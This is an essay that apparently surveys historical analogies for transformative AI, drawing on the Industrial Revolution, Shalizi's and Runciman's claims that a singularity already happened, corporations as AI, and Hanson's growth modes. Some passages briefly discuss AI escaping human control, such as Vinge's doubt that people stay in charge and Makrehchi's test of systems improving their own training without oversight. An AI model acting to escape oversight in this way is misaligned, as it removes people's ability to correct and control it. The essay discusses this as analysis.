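# Historical analogies for transformative AI: the singularity and earlier social change

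## The singularity, transformative AI and how historical analogies work

People who try to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to society have little direct evidence, because the largest effects they have in mind have not happened yet. So they argue from earlier upheavals. They most often cite the Industrial Revolution, the economic change in Britain from about the 1760s to the 1830s, followed by the rise of modern states and corporations. Some writers conclude from this history that everything could change within a few years, and others that such change takes generations and people adapt to it, often based on the same decades of British history.

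To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know what "singularity" and "transformative AI" mean, and roughly what happened in Britain and what an argument from history has to establish.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For instance, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x falls towards 0. The use of the word for human history goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. He described the conversation in a single sentence and did not say outright which of the two men chose the word. Whoever did may have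 deliberately used "essential singularity" in its strict sense. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit, not even infinity.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, often dated 1965) described how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".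 His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the word "singularity" its present use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he considered computer networks that "wake up", people joined very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain as possible routes. Vinge quoted both the obituary and the passage on the intelligence explosion. The three texts contain at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others, although it is easy to read them as stages of one idea.

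One claim is about accelerating growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad says that a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, such as world output, computing power or machine intelligence, and holds that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will end in a break in human history. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage accelerates only in the sense that it adds more each year, and it can still grow slowly. At 2 percent a year, Thorstad points out, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If the quantity doubles every two years, the same increase takes about twenty. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster still because the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

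The failure of prediction is a separate issue from fast growth, because it concerns the people making the predictions. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. Fast growth does not by itself make the future unpredictable. Vinge based his own forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which was fast and fairly predictable. Slow change can also defeat prediction if it goes on long enough. Few people in the England of 1750 could have described the England of 1900.

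Vinge was most concerned with the end of human primacy, when people would no longer be the most capable beings or the ones who decide. He called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of "normal progress". Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He doubted that people would stay in charge once superhuman minds existed, since a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

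There is much more historical evidence bearing on some of the three claims than on others. Economic growth has a long but patchy record, and there are many cases of people failing to foresee what was coming in their own time. There is almost no precedent for the loss of human primacy. Vinge chose the rise of humans among the animals as his comparison, rather than the Industrial Revolution.

### Transformative AI

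Because "singularity" has so many associations, many researchers prefer a plainer term. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained that his organisation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that sets off a transition comparable in importance to the rise of farming or of industry, or an even bigger one. The AI doesn't have to be conscious or resemble the human mind, and it could lack many human abilities and still qualify if its effects were large enough.

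Karnofsky knew that this left much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition with three ways to qualify:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of total wages.
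- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Readers still underestimated the size of the change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

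Other definitions use the same comparison. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four, two of which name the industrial revolution. The other two are vaguer, and one mentions only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". They complained that even the definitions that name a revolution leave it unclear what "comparable" would mean. They proposed distinguishing three kinds of change: a practically irreversible change in one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; the broad effect of a technology such as electricity; and a change in the whole way of life on the scale of farming or industry. This division is sensible, because much confusion comes from people using "transformative" for AI's effect on, say, banking while their listeners think of the industrial revolution.

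Economists also use the term. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). This is easier to measure, but it is still a comparison with the past. The same three economists' *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, written for a volume of conference papers, uses the older comparison in its first sentence, describing perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution.

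Transformative AI is by definition AI that would change society as much as industrialisation did, so anyone who predicts it is already making that comparison. The definition covers only the size of the change. It does not imply that the change would take as long, that wages would first lag and then rise, or that new institutions would develop to deal with it. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

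Karnofsky justified this yardstick by pointing out that two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. He therefore thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented, but two cases are little evidence of how often such transitions happen. His stronger point is that both revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by applying their intelligence. If so, machines that supply intelligence would supply what drove the earlier changes. However, economic historians disagree about how much of industrialisation was due to ideas rather than coal, wages or trade.

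### Britain before and after

To indicate how big "as big as industrialisation" is, the table gives round textbook figures for Britain. The 1750 figures are reconstructions, because the first census was not until 1801, and the figures for towns use somewhat different definitions at the two dates.

| | About 1750 | About 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head (1750 = 100) | 100 | about 270 |
| Population of Great Britain | about 7.5 million | about 37 million |
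| Share living in towns (England; England and Wales in 1900) | about a fifth | about three-quarters |
| Life expectancy at birth (England; England and Wales in 1900) | upper 30s | upper 40s |

Population grew about fivefold and output per head somewhat less than threefold, so total output rose about thirteenfold. Over 150 years, output per head grew only about two-thirds of one percent a year. That is slow by the standards of a modern economy, even though people now treat this upheaval as the measure of radical change. The upheaval was new in that output per head kept growing while the population multiplied.

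The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines productivity as output per unit of input, and labour productivity as output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour, capital or land does not explain. It is used as a measure of better methods, though it also includes measurement errors. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it sets the weight given to labour in the calculation. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and capital by 2 percent, and the labour share is 60 percent. Inputs then account for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points of growth, and total factor productivity accounts for the other 1.6.

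A machine complements labour if it makes workers more valuable, and substitutes for labour if it does their work without them. One machine can do both. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models both effects. Within a single task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the job. Across tasks they are complements, because a finished product needs many tasks. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper than another, its relative use rises by only about 5 percent, and spending shifts towards the tasks that did not get cheaper. If people do those tasks, they gain. Published estimates of this elasticity fall on both sides of 1, the value at which spending would not shift.

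### What makes an analogy good

An analogy takes a relation, usually a causal one, from a source case where the outcome is known and applies it to a target case where the outcome is unknown. The conclusion follows only if the target shares the cause that produced the outcome in the source case. Other resemblances, however striking, hardly matter. If the cause is weaker in the target, or something new counteracts it, the conclusion is weaker too.

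The choice of historical analogy matters for proposals to govern AI. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear technology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that this model might suit AI that poses serious and broad risks, takes large resources to acquire, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The looser arrangements used for the Internet might be enough for AI that poses little risk, while the history of genetic engineering is a better guide for AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. The right analogy therefore depends on facts about AI that nuclear history can't provide.

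The choice of historical analogy can settle the conclusion almost unnoticed. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, contrasts two invented lives. Thomas, born in rural Georgia in 1865, grows up behind a mule-drawn plough and dies in 1945, the year of the atomic bomb. Mary lives from 1945 to 2025 and sees a great deal happen, but laws, companies and schools stay much the same. The essay also describes an English labourer born in 1760, who might have died in 1820 still digging ditches as he always had. Comparing AI to different "industrial revolutions" can therefore point to opposite policies. Existing institutions may cope with some adaptation if AI is like the First Industrial Revolution, but they may not if it is like the years from 1865 to 1945.

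Knowing a lot of history does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail, and Ulam thought this shaped his political forecasts, most of which came true. But after the Second World War, von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not happen.

A familiar argument is that AI will create new jobs because earlier machines did. The source case is mechanisation since the eighteenth century, when machines took over spinning, weaving and threshing without causing a lasting collapse in employment. The usual explanation has two parts. Machines did only some of the tasks, and as goods became cheaper, demand grew for the work that remained. New kinds of work also appeared that people could do better or more cheaply than any machine of the time. The argument applies to AI only if AI also leaves people a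 large and growing amount of work at which they have the advantage.

Whether AI will create enough new tasks for people to replace those it automates is an open question, and formal models do not settle it. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the modeller chooses how many new tasks for people appear per automated task. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Even so, wages in other occupations, such as construction, end up 34 percent above where they would have been without AI. Displaced office workers can still use the old remedy of moving into other occupations. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and largely for that reason it stops at 2030. If machines took over physical work too, displaced workers would lose many of these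 alternatives.

Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero in the long run, even though people keep some economic role. The prediction that there will still be jobs could therefore prove true even if most income went to the owners of machines. The analogy with mechanisation is reasonable for as long as AI leaves whole classes of work to people, and nobody can tell from the past how long that will be.

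### Four views and four questions

Four views stand out among people who argue about AI from history. The first is that the singularity has already happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi places it in the industrialisation of the long nineteenth century. The second is that growth speeds up in steps, from foraging to farming to industry, and that AI may bring the next step. The third, more cautious view expects AI to spread as steam and electricity did, with large effects that take decades to arrive. The fourth view opposes the other three and holds that no earlier change is a close precedent, because no earlier machine could take over thinking.

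They disagree on four questions about the past: how fast industrialisation was, why population growth stopped accelerating after doing so for so long, who gained from the new machines and when, and how people came to govern the states and corporations that industry made so much stronger.

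## The view that the singularity has already happened

Some people think the singularity has already happened. Cosma Shalizi and David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, have each developed a version of this view. They agree that vast impersonal systems took over much of human life as the world industrialised, and that AI is a later system of the same kind. They disagree about what sort of thing these systems are, which affects how far the systems' history can guide us about AI.

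### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi (2010) set out the idea in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a blog post of a few hundred words, and called it a "semi-crank pet notion" that he had held for years. (In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so the title places the singularity in our past.) He wrote that the singularity was what historians call the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". In support, he listed six things that people expect of a singularity and said that each had already happened.

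Shalizi began with technical growth that is exponential but so unpredictable that even geniuses fail to extrapolate it. He gave no examples, but they are easy to find. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's coal use could not keep growing as it had. He considered petroleum but dismissed it, and thought no other fuel was likely to take coal's place either.

His second item is a disorienting transformation of human life that reached ecology, mentality and social organisation. The growth of towns is the clearest evidence of the change in social organisation. The third is the annihilation of space and time, a phrase Victorians often used about railways and the telegraph. News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship before the transatlantic cable of 1866, and minutes afterwards. The fourth item, that people embraced their fusion with machines, is more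 doubtful. Factory workers worked at the pace of the engine, but few of them embraced it, and the enthusiasts were mostly artists such as the Italian Futurists.

Most of the argument rests on the last two items. Shalizi says that the period created vast, inhuman, distributed systems that process information, communicate and control, namely the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. He applies to them Nietzsche's phrase for the state, "the coldest of all cold monsters". He says they treat people, including their own staff, like straw dogs, the figures that the ancient Chinese honoured during a ritual and then threw away. His sixth item is these systems' implacable drive to expand and to pull more and more of the world into their workings.

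The checklist can't settle very much because it has no thresholds. Someone could tick several of the same items for the first farming states, which also changed the landscape, kept records on their subjects and expanded. The list also leaves out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. In its place, Shalizi offers the fifth item, markets and bureaucracies, which he describes as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". His view depends largely on whether they are a good enough substitute for superhuman intelligence.

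### When it ended, if it did

The economic historian Brad DeLong gave Shalizi's post a clearer test, which is how much the economy changes within a century. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, points out that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Historians had to look across something like 500 years to see it change, so it was the background to what kings and churches did. Since about 1750 it has changed fast enough to drive the history of a single century. In a preface added when he reposted the piece, DeLong dates "the real singularity in human history" to 1776–1914.

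Historians can apply this test, and industrialisation passes it. But it makes the singularity less exotic, an acceleration that brought economic change within the span of a few generations. DeLong also doesn't think the change is complete. He divides it into a first stage, from 1750 to 1870, which opened the possibilities, and a second, from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to grow into. In 2013 he estimated that at least a quarter of the world's 7.2 billion people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. Only a tenth lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

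In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason agreed with Shalizi that the singularity was over, and would only have replaced "self-regulating market system" with "Capital". He added that innovation over the past half-century had been slower "by any reasonable metric" than in any other fifty-year period since the end of the eighteenth century, but did not name a metric. A reader objected that much of the world, including China, was still industrialising rapidly.

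Shalizi no longer seems to insist that the singularity was over by 1918. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that it began two centuries ago, and they count AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is still under way. The two positions could be reconciled if the break was over by 1918 but its consequences continue. Still, a singularity lasting more than two hundred years lacks much of the suddenness that led people to use the word.

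### Large models as the latest social technology

Shalizi's fifth item has since grown into a theory of present-day AI, set out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article he co-wrote. The article classes large models such as chatbots with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, and rejects the idea that the models are intelligent agents in the making.

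On their account, these all produce lossy summaries, which leave out most of the detail and can't be turned back into the original. The standard example, which they take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is a price. Suppose a mine floods and tin becomes scarce. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the flood. They couldn't work out from the price what had happened, and they don't need to. Similarly, an election result condenses the opinions of millions of voters, and a census category condenses the circumstances of everyone officials put in it.

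A large language model estimates which words tend to follow which in an enormous body of human writing, and people can then use it to summarise, translate or recast what others wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were used to train it.

The underlying theory comes from Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and public administration. Simon held that people can't take in the complexity of the world, so they settle for solutions that are good enough and build institutions that divide up the work of knowing. Industrial societies had to do this for millions of strangers at once. Farrell and Shalizi write that as a result, people became what DeLong calls an "anthology intelligence", able to apply the accumulated knowledge of many to one large end.

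The summaries also affect who gains. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago, where the grain trade sorted the harvest into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. This made trade much easier. But the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could mix just enough good grain into a poor lot to lift the blend into a better grade. The farmers felt the owners were stealing from them, and had trouble organising against a scheme that looked merely technical.

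This is the most convincing part of the view because it identifies a mechanism that the old cases and the new one share. Whoever controls a summary has an advantage over the people it summarises. If that advantage helped give grain merchants and census offices their power, it should also favour the owners of large models, as Farrell and colleagues expect. They also expect these models to work best on what is common in their training data and worst on what is rare, which could make a culture more uniform.

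The mechanism covers less of AI than it may have seemed to in March 2025, when the article appeared. The four writers said that making models larger would not turn them into agents, though they thought an artificial system could in principle one day seek the truth and set its own goals as people do. Companies now sell many large models as agents that pursue a task through a long series of steps, using other software along the way. Prices and census categories do nothing comparable, whatever goes on inside the models.

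Some of what AI produces does not come from human examples. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move, which originated in games the program played against itself. AlphaGo is not a language model, so the case does not directly refute Farrell and his colleagues, but it does show that "a summary of human culture" is too narrow a description of AI in general.

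### Runciman's two singularities

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) starts from states and corporations instead of markets. He says that for hundreds of years people have been building artificial versions of themselves, with superhuman powers, to escape their own limitations. The United Kingdom and the oil company BP are two examples.

Runciman finds the idea at the beginning of *Leviathan* (1651), in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself as a watch does. Hobbes called the state an artificial man that people assemble for their own protection, larger and stronger than a natural man. Runciman asks how literally anyone can take this comparison. The state is not a robot, because nobody can see or touch it. It is a little like an algorithm, in the way that a recipe is, because a recipe produces food even though nobody can eat the recipe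 itself.

Writing just after the English Civil War, Hobbes thought that people in groups were usually stupider than the same people on their own. He credited the state with the power to act, but never with a mind. Runciman therefore calls it an artificial agent rather than an AI, one whose decisions are recognisably human but whose reach is far beyond any human being's.

Hobbes also wanted a state that would keep working whether its rulers were clever or foolish. This explains how states and corporations can outlive their members, since they don't age, though they can break down. In 2015 the British government paid off bonds that included debts from the South Sea Bubble of 1720, which nobody alive had agreed to. But long life isn't guaranteed. By one estimate, a typical large American company in the S&P 500 index had a life of 60 years in the 1950s and has less than 20 today, which is shorter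 than many careers.

Rome and the Catholic Church were also powerful and long-lived, but Runciman argues that modern states and companies are something new because they are replicable. People in earlier times found it very hard to move a form of government or business from one place to another. Modern states and companies seem to follow a blueprint that works in very different conditions. Runciman points to Denmark and South Korea, which are both rich and have little else in common.

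Runciman's First Singularity centres on the spread of these forms. Within about two centuries, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure became available to ordinary people. The Second Singularity would be the one futurists expect from AI, in which thinking machines change what it is to be human. Runciman does not claim that it will happen, but says that if it does, it will happen in a world still dominated by states and corporations, which paid for AI and are now competing to control it.

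How much states and corporations contributed to the first transformation is less clear. Runciman lists other names and explanations for it, among them the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck, and says only that modern states and corporations "facilitated it". This weak claim is probably true, but the dates make a stronger one slightly harder to defend. He puts the start of the modern state in the seventeenth century, well over a hundred years before growth took off, so such a state cannot have been sufficient by itself.

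Two science fiction writers compared corporations with AI before Runciman did, within weeks of each other at the end of 2017. Charles Stross called them "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British act let people register a company for a fee instead of seeking a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He argues that a company must bring in revenue or die, whatever it makes, and likens this to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Unlike Runciman, Stross does not conclude that the singularity has already happened, because he rejects talk of a singularity altogether and considers it a religion in disguise.

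In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang compared corporations to the AI that technology billionaires fear, and used the comparison against people who worry about AI. He suggested that the billionaires fear a machine that will stop at nothing because their own companies behave that way, and that they have unconsciously made a devil in their own image. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that corporations and future AIs might both pursue a goal without regard for the rest of what people value, but argued that a predicted thing's resemblance to an existing one is no evidence against the prediction. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars in important ways, yet nobody concludes from the existence of stars that there will never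 be fusion power.

Alexander is right about the logic, although several of his readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism and that his essay was never meant to prove AI harmless. Alexander's reply applies to anyone who is reassured by the claim that the singularity has already happened. If the industrial revolution was a singularity, then singularities are possible, and there could be another.

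### Whether such systems have purposes

Shalizi and Runciman disagree about how to describe what they have found. When Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to expand, he apologised for the word. He thought "agenda" and "purpose" would be worse, because they make these systems sound like people and hide how strange they are. Farrell and colleagues argue that people describe them this way anyway because large social systems are hard to think about, and people have always passed on what they know through stories with characters in them. They place chatbots in this tradition, as "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit."

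For Runciman, by contrast, the ability to act defines a state or a corporation. He doubts that anyone can explain how these bodies came to dominate the world without granting them some quality beyond the thoughts and actions of their members. He also has a political reason, which is that people who think of the state as nothing more than themselves are likely to excuse it for the choices it makes on their behalf.

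Part of this disagreement is about words, because Shalizi could accept most of Runciman's account of the state as an artificial person. Runciman separates acting from thinking, and his example is a thermostat, which turns on the heating without knowing what it does or why. He also notes that "person" comes from the word for an actor's mask. Calling the state an artificial person in this old sense means that others treat it as the one who speaks and acts, and it leaves open whether the state has a mind.

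The remaining disagreement between Shalizi and Runciman comes from their choice of examples. A market has no office, no bank account and nobody who decides on its behalf, so no one can sue it or sign a contract with it. "Purpose" is too human a word for a market. A company has all three, and its board can vote to commit it to a course of action that some directors oppose. Shalizi seems right about markets and Runciman about companies, and each probably makes too much of his best case. Bureaucracies fall between the two, because an office can apply its rules mechanically while the state it belongs to goes to war.

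Some AI systems resemble markets. Software that picks the next video for a billion viewers, for example, aggregates what people do and shifts their attention without any plan that a critic could expose. Other systems, which have a goal, a budget and permission to act on someone's behalf, are closer to companies. The question of who is responsible for harm arises differently in the two cases, and a single analogy for "AI" would obscure that difference.

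### Which singularity it was

The industrial revolution does not fit all three senses of "singularity" equally well.

Growth did accelerate. Before modern times, according to Stross, it could not exceed about 0.1 percent a year over the long run, a rate at which an economy takes almost 700 years to double. Between 1750 and 1900 British output grew by roughly 1.7 percent a year, doubling about every 40 years. But the leading economies then settled into fairly steady growth. Shalizi himself calls the growth "exponential", and this history shows one upward shift in the growth rate, without the continuing acceleration of hyperbolic growth.

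The claim that prediction failed fits the long run better than the short run. Stross says that for most of human existence, ordinary people could expect life in fifty years' time to look like life fifty years earlier, but that for about the past three centuries they could not. That predictability is permanently lost. But when Stross wrote fiction set ten years ahead, he used to assume that about 90 percent of that future already existed, another 9 percent was predictable from trends, and only 1 percent was unpredictable. He thinks the shares have since moved to 80, 15 and 5. These figures are a novelist's rule of thumb, but if they are even roughly right, ten-year forecasts worked well long after 1918. Industrialisation reduced how far ahead people could predict, but it did not put up the opaque wall that Vinge described.

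The end of human primacy fits worst. Many people did lose control over their own lives to employers, officials and prices, and Shalizi's straw dogs are a fair image of how that felt. But the officials were people, and so were the buyers and sellers whose bids set the prices. No being more capable than humans appeared. Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover* quotes Runciman's remark that, although the state is artificial, humans "are the source of its ability to function". Runciman himself says that states and corporations have not yet been able to entirely escape their human origins, and that thinking machines might change this.

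So his Second Singularity would include systems that no longer depend on people, which his first one lacked. The industrial revolution is good evidence that societies can go through enormous, unforeseeable change under pressure from systems that nobody fully controls, but it is poor evidence about what happens when such systems stop depending on people, because the systems of that period always did.

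### Corporations think with human brains

Some critics reject the claim that corporations are an example of superintelligence. They argue that corporations rely on human brains to think, can't be copied, and don't redesign themselves quickly. The best-known of these critics is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for longer than almost anyone.

The limits of human brains show up when a task can't be divided into parts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the leading chess player of the time, played an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on every move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after a hard game. Adding thousands of players to a team does not produce one who sees deeper than the best of them. By contrast, companies routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do, because that work can be divided.

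AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says they are, but "only in a limited sense". It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories of superintelligence: minds that are faster, minds that combine many lesser minds, and minds whose thinking is better in kind. Corporations come closest to the second, though Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any human group today. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), calls corporations AIs made from people, but poor ones, which pass information down a hierarchy well and up it badly.

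Another post on the same site, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, takes the opposite side. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and argues that the whole is intelligent. Economists already model organisations as having preferences, and organisations are very good at bringing about what they prefer. The post also reports Luke Muehlhauser's objection that organisations should not count as intelligences of the relevant kind because they are less versatile than a human being. This objection is fair for most firms, which do a few things well, but weaker for a large state, which runs hospitals, armies and observatories at once.

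Runciman's reply to the objection that states and corporations consist of people addresses a slightly different objection. He shows that they can work regardless of which people they have, so their power does not reduce to their members' talents. This is enough to make them agents, but it doesn't make them clever. Runciman doesn't claim that it does, since on his reading of Hobbes the state is no smarter than the rest of us. His history is therefore not evidence about superhuman intelligence.

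Runciman's terms are most likely to mislead when applied to copying. When he calls modern states and corporations replicable, he means that people can set up new ones on the same pattern. Each new one still has to recruit staff, train them and earn their trust, which takes years and often fails. A government that copies Denmark's constitution, for example, doesn't get Denmark's civil servants. A computer program can be copied in minutes, with exactly the same skills, for as many machines as there are to run it.

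Companies do try to redesign how they think. They hire consultants, reorganise departments and buy better computers, which help them design still better ones. These efforts have not been enough to cause Good's intelligence explosion, but in every round so far, people of much the same ability as their grandparents had to do the thinking. The slowness of corporate self-improvement is therefore only weak evidence about how quickly AI could improve itself without relying on human brains.

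These objections are strong for the past, but they may be getting weaker. Stross observes that corporations depended wholly on human employees for their internal operations for their first century and a half. Now they keep each person only until software can do the job more efficiently. A company that had replaced most of its staff with software would no longer rely on human brains for its thinking, and parts of it would be easy to copy. Runciman fears an alliance between states, corporations and machines that leaves people out. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Smith concludes that states and corporations are our best means of restraining AI, but that they currently use it in ways that undermine our freedom.

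### Whether there has ever been a singularity at all

The computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi thinks history contains no examples of a singularity. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), he reviews seven events that came close: the invention of writing, the Black Death, the printing press, the Columbian exchange of crops, diseases and people after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He calls them phase transitions, meaning fast changes that people could still govern. The Industrial Revolution raised growth above its old limit, he says, but it came in waves, and politics and resources constrained it. Nuclear weapons put civilisation at risk, but ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties.

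Makrehchi and Shalizi disagree partly about what "singularity" means. For Makrehchi, it would involve AI systems improving themselves beyond human control, oversight failing, and wealth becoming concentrated enough to destabilise governments. Steam engines and ledgers did not bring about these changes. Shalizi could agree but reply that this standard comes from science fiction, while the changes he lists actually happened.

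A more serious difficulty is that Makrehchi could hardly have reached a different result. He looks at past upheavals and finds that people eventually brought each of them under control. If one had ended in permanent loss of control, there might be no historians to record it, or none free to do so. His seven cases show that large changes are often survivable, but they give little idea of how often such changes go wrong. The word "eventually" also obscures heavy losses. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and the diseases that followed Columbus killed most of the inhabitants of the Americas, where it was mostly the conquerors who absorbed the shock into new institutions, not the societies that had suffered it.

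Makrehchi does not rely on history alone. He proposes five tests for whether AI is still following the usual course:

- whether simple trends go on predicting how well AI systems perform;
- whether the systems begin to improve their own training without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows;
- whether computing power, energy and data remain scarce;
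- whether labour markets, schools and courts adapt within years or buckle within months.

In 2025 he found signs of both continuity and rupture, and concluded that AI was governable in its typical effects but might not be in its extreme ones. The tests are more useful than that conclusion because people can apply them again as the systems change. The self-improvement test deserves particular attention because it shows whether people are still part of the improvement loop, as they always have been in the past.

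When applied to the past, the last test should compare the speed of a change with how quickly institutions can respond to it. Makrehchi expects adaptation within years if things are normal, but nineteenth-century Britain took decades to regulate its factories and to send every child to school. By that measure, industrialisation overwhelmed Britain's institutions. British society came through because industrialisation also took decades, which gave each generation time to respond to what had happened to the one before. Its success with a slow transformation does not show that it could have managed a fast one.

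## The view that growth speeds up in steps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used the whole of human history to estimate how fast the next transformation might be. Growth in world output has sped up at least twice, when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. Hanson calculated that if growth sped up once more by a similar factor, the economy could double in about two weeks. Other writers see the same history as one smooth curve that keeps getting steeper, and some doubt that anyone knows enough about the distant past to tell which view is right.

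### Hanson's three growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant rate, set by one way of living. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000) describes two million years of world output as three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry.

Hanson's data came mostly from DeLong, who had taken estimates of past population and assigned an income per head to each date. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, including a genetic estimate that about ten thousand people were alive two million years ago. That gave him 54 data points.

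Hanson first tried adding up several exponential curves, each with its own starting size and doubling time, and chose the values that best fit the data. In such a sum, a slow curve that starts larger dominates for a long time before a faster one, present from the beginning but at first too small to notice, overtakes it. He needed four curves for a good fit. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no way of living he could identify and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

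So he replaced the plain sum with a formula that lets a transition be abrupt or gradual:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the older mode, y is the output of the newer one, and a sets how sharply one gives way to the other. If a is 1, total output is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, total output is whichever of the two is bigger, so the growth rate changes abruptly. If a is close to 0, the change takes centuries. With this formula, three modes were enough. The table gives Hanson's estimates and speed-ups calculated from his doubling times.

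| Mode | Output doubles every | Date it becomes dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

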